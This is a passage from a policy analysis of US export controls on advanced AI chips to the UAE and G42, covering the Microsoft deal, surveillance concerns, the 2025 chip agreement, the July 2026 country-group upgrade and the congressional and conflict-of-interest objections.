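The chairmen also complained that the deal was moving ahead without congressional consultation or clear regulations. Microsoft later said that it had consulted members of both parties while drafting the assurance agreement and had changed it in response. McCaul and Moolenaar themselves mentioned productive conversations with the company. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could ask lawmakers for their views without the government giving Congress a role in deciding which countries get the technology.

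Microsoft's presence is also a safeguard only where Microsoft can see what is happening. G42 wanted to build many times the capacity in its Microsoft agreement, with other partners if necessary. A contract about Azure would offer little protection in a data centre that G42 ran for someone else. American officials seem to have drawn this distinction in October 2025, when they approved chips for American companies in the UAE but left G42 waiting, even though G42 said its controls exceeded the licence conditions. They began to abandon the distinction the next month, when the Commerce Department authorised exports of advanced Nvidia chips to G42, and in July 2026 they dropped the licence requirement for G42 and Core42.

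### Conduct or region?

If the four premises are broadly true of G42, whether Washington should have treated the UAE differently from its neighbours still depends on what a country group is for.

Judging each country by its conduct is fairer and gives governments a reason to behave well. The UAE couldn't change its location next to Saudi Arabia, but it could remove Huawei equipment. Adamson, one of the CSIS scholars, remained wary of the UAE but suggested listing specific security requirements it could meet to move up. That would have given Emirati officials the road map they said they lacked.

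The region still matters, because smugglers can move to whichever country has the loosest rules. Freeing one Gulf state from controls could therefore draw in buyers from the others. That justifies watching the UAE's re-exports closely, but not treating every country in the region the same way.

Al Olama's request for the UAE to be judged separately could also hurt his case, because the UAE's record includes more than fighter jets. Biden officials accused the country of letting Russia get around American sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2021 they pressed it to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that they suspected had a military purpose, and leaked intelligence in 2023 suggested that construction was continuing. A fair assessment of the UAE's conduct would include these episodes as well as the scrapped Huawei equipment.

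Freifeld reports that when the Commerce Department upgraded the UAE in July 2026, it cited the country's decades of work against Iran and its proxies, its help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and its trade with and investments in the United States. These are reasons to reward an ally, but they are little evidence of whether a Chinese company could rent chips in Abu Dhabi.

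### Surveillance

Almost all of the argument so far is about whether the UAE would let China get access to American technology. But the Emirati state would also use that technology itself. It could keep every chip and model away from China and still use them against its own critics.

According to CSIS, Wired described in January 2025 how the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a company it controlled, had spent years covertly hacking and conducting mass surveillance against journalists, human rights activists and political opponents. DarkMatter was dissolved after a public scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. Sheikh Tahnoon ties G42 even more closely to the government because he has a job at the company and is also national security adviser.

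McCaul and Moolenaar mentioned G42's digital surveillance work among their concerns, but they asked only for an assessment of its ties to China. Adamson thought the UAE had done little to answer the objection, though it had been eager to reassure Washington about China. She added that human rights were not a high priority for the Trump administration, so the UAE had little reason to try harder.

The best reply is that the Microsoft deal reportedly forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. This ban is a real concession, but it is hard to enforce against a government that treats surveillance as a matter of national security, especially on a cloud whose encryption keeps foreign governments from reading the data. The ban also does not cover chips G42 buys for itself.

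If the export controls are meant only to keep chips from China, Emirati surveillance matters mainly as evidence about the people running G42. But the Biden administration named mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, and Al Olama's assurances about partnership with the United States do not address what the Emirati state might do with the technology at home.

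## How US policy on the UAE changed under Trump, and why

After Donald Trump returned to office, opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule had about four months to persuade him to drop it before companies had to comply.

### Lobbying and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the Biden limits. According to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026), they argued that the limits would stop American companies from supplying allies, which would then turn to China. Both companies had sales at stake. Their warning about China was also more plausible for cloud services and networks than for advanced chips, which Chinese firms struggled to mass-produce.

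Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington in March 2025 to make the Emirati case, the same month the White House announced the $1.4 trillion investment pledge. He and G42 executives returned several times that year to ask for chips. Semafor reported that G42 was meanwhile adding computing capacity inside the United States, where it needed no export licence.

On 13 May, two days before Trump visited Abu Dhabi, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement. It never wrote a replacement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

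The UAE was still subject to licensing after the rescission because BIS went back to enforcing the 2023 requirement, which covered the UAE as a member of D:4. That grouping, which Al Olama had complained about in 2024, was once again the main legal obstacle. Poland and Switzerland, which had been in Tier 2 with the UAE, faced no such requirement, so the UAE was worse off relative to them.

### The agreement of 15 May 2025

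During Trump's visit, the two governments agreed on a framework for technology cooperation, the AI Acceleration Partnership. It included a 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt. By comparison, the three sites that G42 and Khazna had been building for Microsoft totalled only 160 megawatts. In return, the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure, a commitment it reaffirmed in 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

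The reported allowance was 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42. Accounts differ on how long it would last. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE* (June 2026) describes a preliminary agreement covering five years, while MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026) gives 2025 to 2027.

Either way, the numbers were far above the Biden limits. By CSIS's conversion, the old country cap would have allowed about 13,000 GB300s over three years. If the UAE bought 500,000 GB300s a year, its annual imports would be more than 38 times that three-year total. G42's share alone would be about 385,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than the roughly 320,000 it could have held in total by the end of 2027 as a Validated End User.

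The division of the chips partly resembled Biden's approach, since most were presumably for American companies. Some Pentagon officials under Trump also doubted that G42 would ever separate completely from China, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

### A year's wait for the chips

The agreement left the licence requirement in place, and approvals were slow. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delays to disputes within the administration. It also reports that the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before the department authorised sales, a demand that had little to do with whether the chips would be safe.

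BIS first approved chips for American companies in the UAE, including Microsoft and Oracle, but not for G42. Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions".

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department finally authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that Humain, a Saudi AI company, got permission to buy the same number that day. Al Olama had asked Washington a year and a half earlier not to group the UAE with other countries, but the UAE's leading AI company received the same terms as its Saudi rival.

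The allowance was about a third of what G42 had sought for a single year, and enough for a data centre of roughly 100 megawatts. But at about 135,000 H100-equivalents, it was more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have let G42 hold by the end of 2025, even with Validated End User status. The Emirati ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), credited the "confidence" between the two countries and, in the same statement, listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chipmaking.

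In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the ambassador confirmed that the first Nvidia chips had arrived and that more were on the way, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. He did not say how many.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS replaced this case-by-case licensing, which covered a short list of buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, moved the UAE from country groups D:3 (countries of concern over chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 to A:5.

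Joining A:5 would normally have ended the chip licence requirement for everyone in the UAE, but BIS wrote an exception to prevent that. A seller can ship AI chips there without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Does not cover state-owned companies or contractors |
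| G42 and Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | No | BIS intends to "favorably review" applications |
| Any other company | No | May ask BIS to add it to the list |

The approved buyers face no cap, which gives them much looser terms than either the AI Diffusion Rule or the reported 2025 quota. Little has changed for most Emirati companies. The state-owned telecoms company e&, which still does business with Huawei, is not on the approved list, so it still needs a licence.

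G42's approval is the least secure. BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list, but Morgan Lewis points out that the text does not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, selling a majority stake to Americans, or something else.

Some general restrictions also remain. A listed buyer can still need a licence, depending on how it plans to use an item or whom it plans to supply, and sellers remain liable if they sell knowing that a violation is likely. But the approval for government agencies contains no special condition about surveillance, so the Emirati state can now buy chips that Microsoft's reported ban on surveillance uses does not cover.

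The commerce secretary, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, decides within 30 days whether a company can join the list. BIS gave no named role to the Pentagon, which had raised some of the earlier doubts about G42.

Saudi Arabia got no equivalent upgrade. Israel already belonged to A:6, which exempted it from the 2023 chip requirement. The UAE now has a higher status than Israel, and its approved buyers can get some military and space technology more easily, but an ordinary Israeli company can still import AI chips more freely than an ordinary Emirati one. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE and doubts that Washington can keep favouring one of the three.

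### Was the upgrade about trust?

BIS gave several reasons for the upgrade, but only the one about safeguards directly addresses the worry that China could get the chips. BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and said that an American export control officer there worked closely with the authorities.

Those arrangements could help catch a smuggler at a port. They are much less useful against remote access, and BIS did not explain how it would detect a Chinese customer renting chips in Abu Dhabi. Four days after the upgrade, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a congressional committee that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin", with only 25 officials stationed overseas. He was asking for more money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but his testimony still makes BIS's confidence in its monitoring harder to accept.

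The UAE's help in the war with Iran supports Al Olama's claim that his country is a close partner. The UAE suffered for that partnership, since Iran attacked the Gulf states in retaliation. But a government can take America's side against Iran and still want good relations with China. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began, which suggests that the Emiratis saw an opportunity in the war.

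Trade and investment are a commercial argument for the change. The UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS valued its direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure probably includes promises, since at an even pace the UAE would have spent less than $200 billion of its ten-year pledge by July 2026. The UAE has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington, which might discourage it from helping China. But Washington might hesitate to punish a breach, because the United States could also lose trade and investment.

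Al Otaiba (2026) welcomed the decision with a similar mix of arguments in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*. He mentioned a $23.8 billion American trade surplus with the UAE and said the United States had already trusted his country with nuclear energy technology and its most advanced defence systems. The point about trust was close to Al Olama's 2024 argument about F-16s, and equally weak on remote access.

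### The security objections and G42's answer

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who served in both the Trump and Biden administrations, called the newly upgraded UAE "a backdoor for China". He also warned that the sales would worsen a US chip shortage and slow the construction of American data centres (Eastland and King, 2026, *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*).

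McGuire's point about the shortage would hold even if every chip in the UAE were secure. BIS said the new access would not compromise American construction, and the Emirati promise of matching investment was presumably meant to help ensure that. But money for American data centres does not increase the number of chips Nvidia can make in a year.

Just Security focuses on what Washington gave up by dropping licences. The government had used them to impose security conditions and restrict remote access by Chinese users, so approved buyers' new purchases would no longer carry those restrictions. The article finds no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China. It refers to state-backed companies "like G42", which makes the change sound broader than it was, since BIS listed only G42 and Core42. Its point about remote access was sound, though BIS's November 2026 rule on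 data centres that supply Chinese companies may close part of the gap.

G42's best answer is a monitoring system it announced in February 2026. The company said it intended to track American chips and control how people use them. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress the next day that the system would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. It would also include a "common operating picture", a shared view that could let American officials confirm that nobody was misusing G42's clusters.

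This would address remote access far more directly than any assurance Al Olama gave. But Helberg described it as voluntary, and in April the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the shared view, although another part of G42's security system was already running, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). In July BIS did not make G42's approval conditional on finishing the shared view. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee also objected to letting a company that wants more chips help define the standard for handling them.

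Helberg also defended the UAE's record, testifying that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut its ties to China, and that the Emirati government had taken "verifiable steps" whenever Washington raised a concern. In July, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed commentary he called "inaccurate", and his company argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

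### The Trump family's deal with Sheikh Tahnoon

Senator Elizabeth Warren had a different objection, to the Trump family's business ties with Sheikh Tahnoon. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to the sheikh agreed to pay about $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, led by Warren, say that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

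In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Democrats list ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule and the G42 approval. In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, Warren (2026) called the July upgrade a "corrupt deal" and demanded that Kessler and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, testify.

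The payments created a serious conflict of interest, but the order of events doesn't prove that they secured approval for the chips. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule helped every Tier 2 country. Humain had no part in the World Liberty purchase but got the same allowance as G42 in November 2025. Helberg argued in February that the UAE had gained nothing it would otherwise have been denied, because the administration wanted to export AI chips.

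His defence is less convincing for the July upgrade, which came five months later and did single out the UAE. The war could also explain that decision, and both motives may have contributed. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

In August, two Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote to Lutnick to ask which changes in Emirati conduct, especially towards China, had convinced the department that the risk of diversion had fallen (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also asked whether Lutnick had discussed the controls with World Liberty or the president's family. Kessler had testified that he himself had not, but did not say whether Lutnick had.

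### War, ownership and Congress

The war helped the UAE win better access to chips, but it also made the country a riskier place to put them. Data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among Iran's first targets, and in July 2026 Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Stargate campus, the first part of the Abu Dhabi cluster, although satellite images suggested that construction was continuing.

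Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than in the United States. According to an analysis in Just Security, a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year would together probably push returns below those in the United States. Al Olama had presented the Emirati expansion as measured, saying the country was not building "blindly" ahead of demand.

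G42 also faced its April 2027 deadline. In September 2026, TNW relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was a new company based in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and the people who described the talks said no final decision had been made. An American majority would give Washington more control over the company, but it would also require a national champion to give up majority Emirati ownership to keep its access.

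Congress may tighten the rules again. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips, which include the GB300, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Warren's office has called the UAE a "country of concern" when describing two of her other chip bills, but it is not clear that the Overwatch Act would cover a country that BIS has just moved into A:5.
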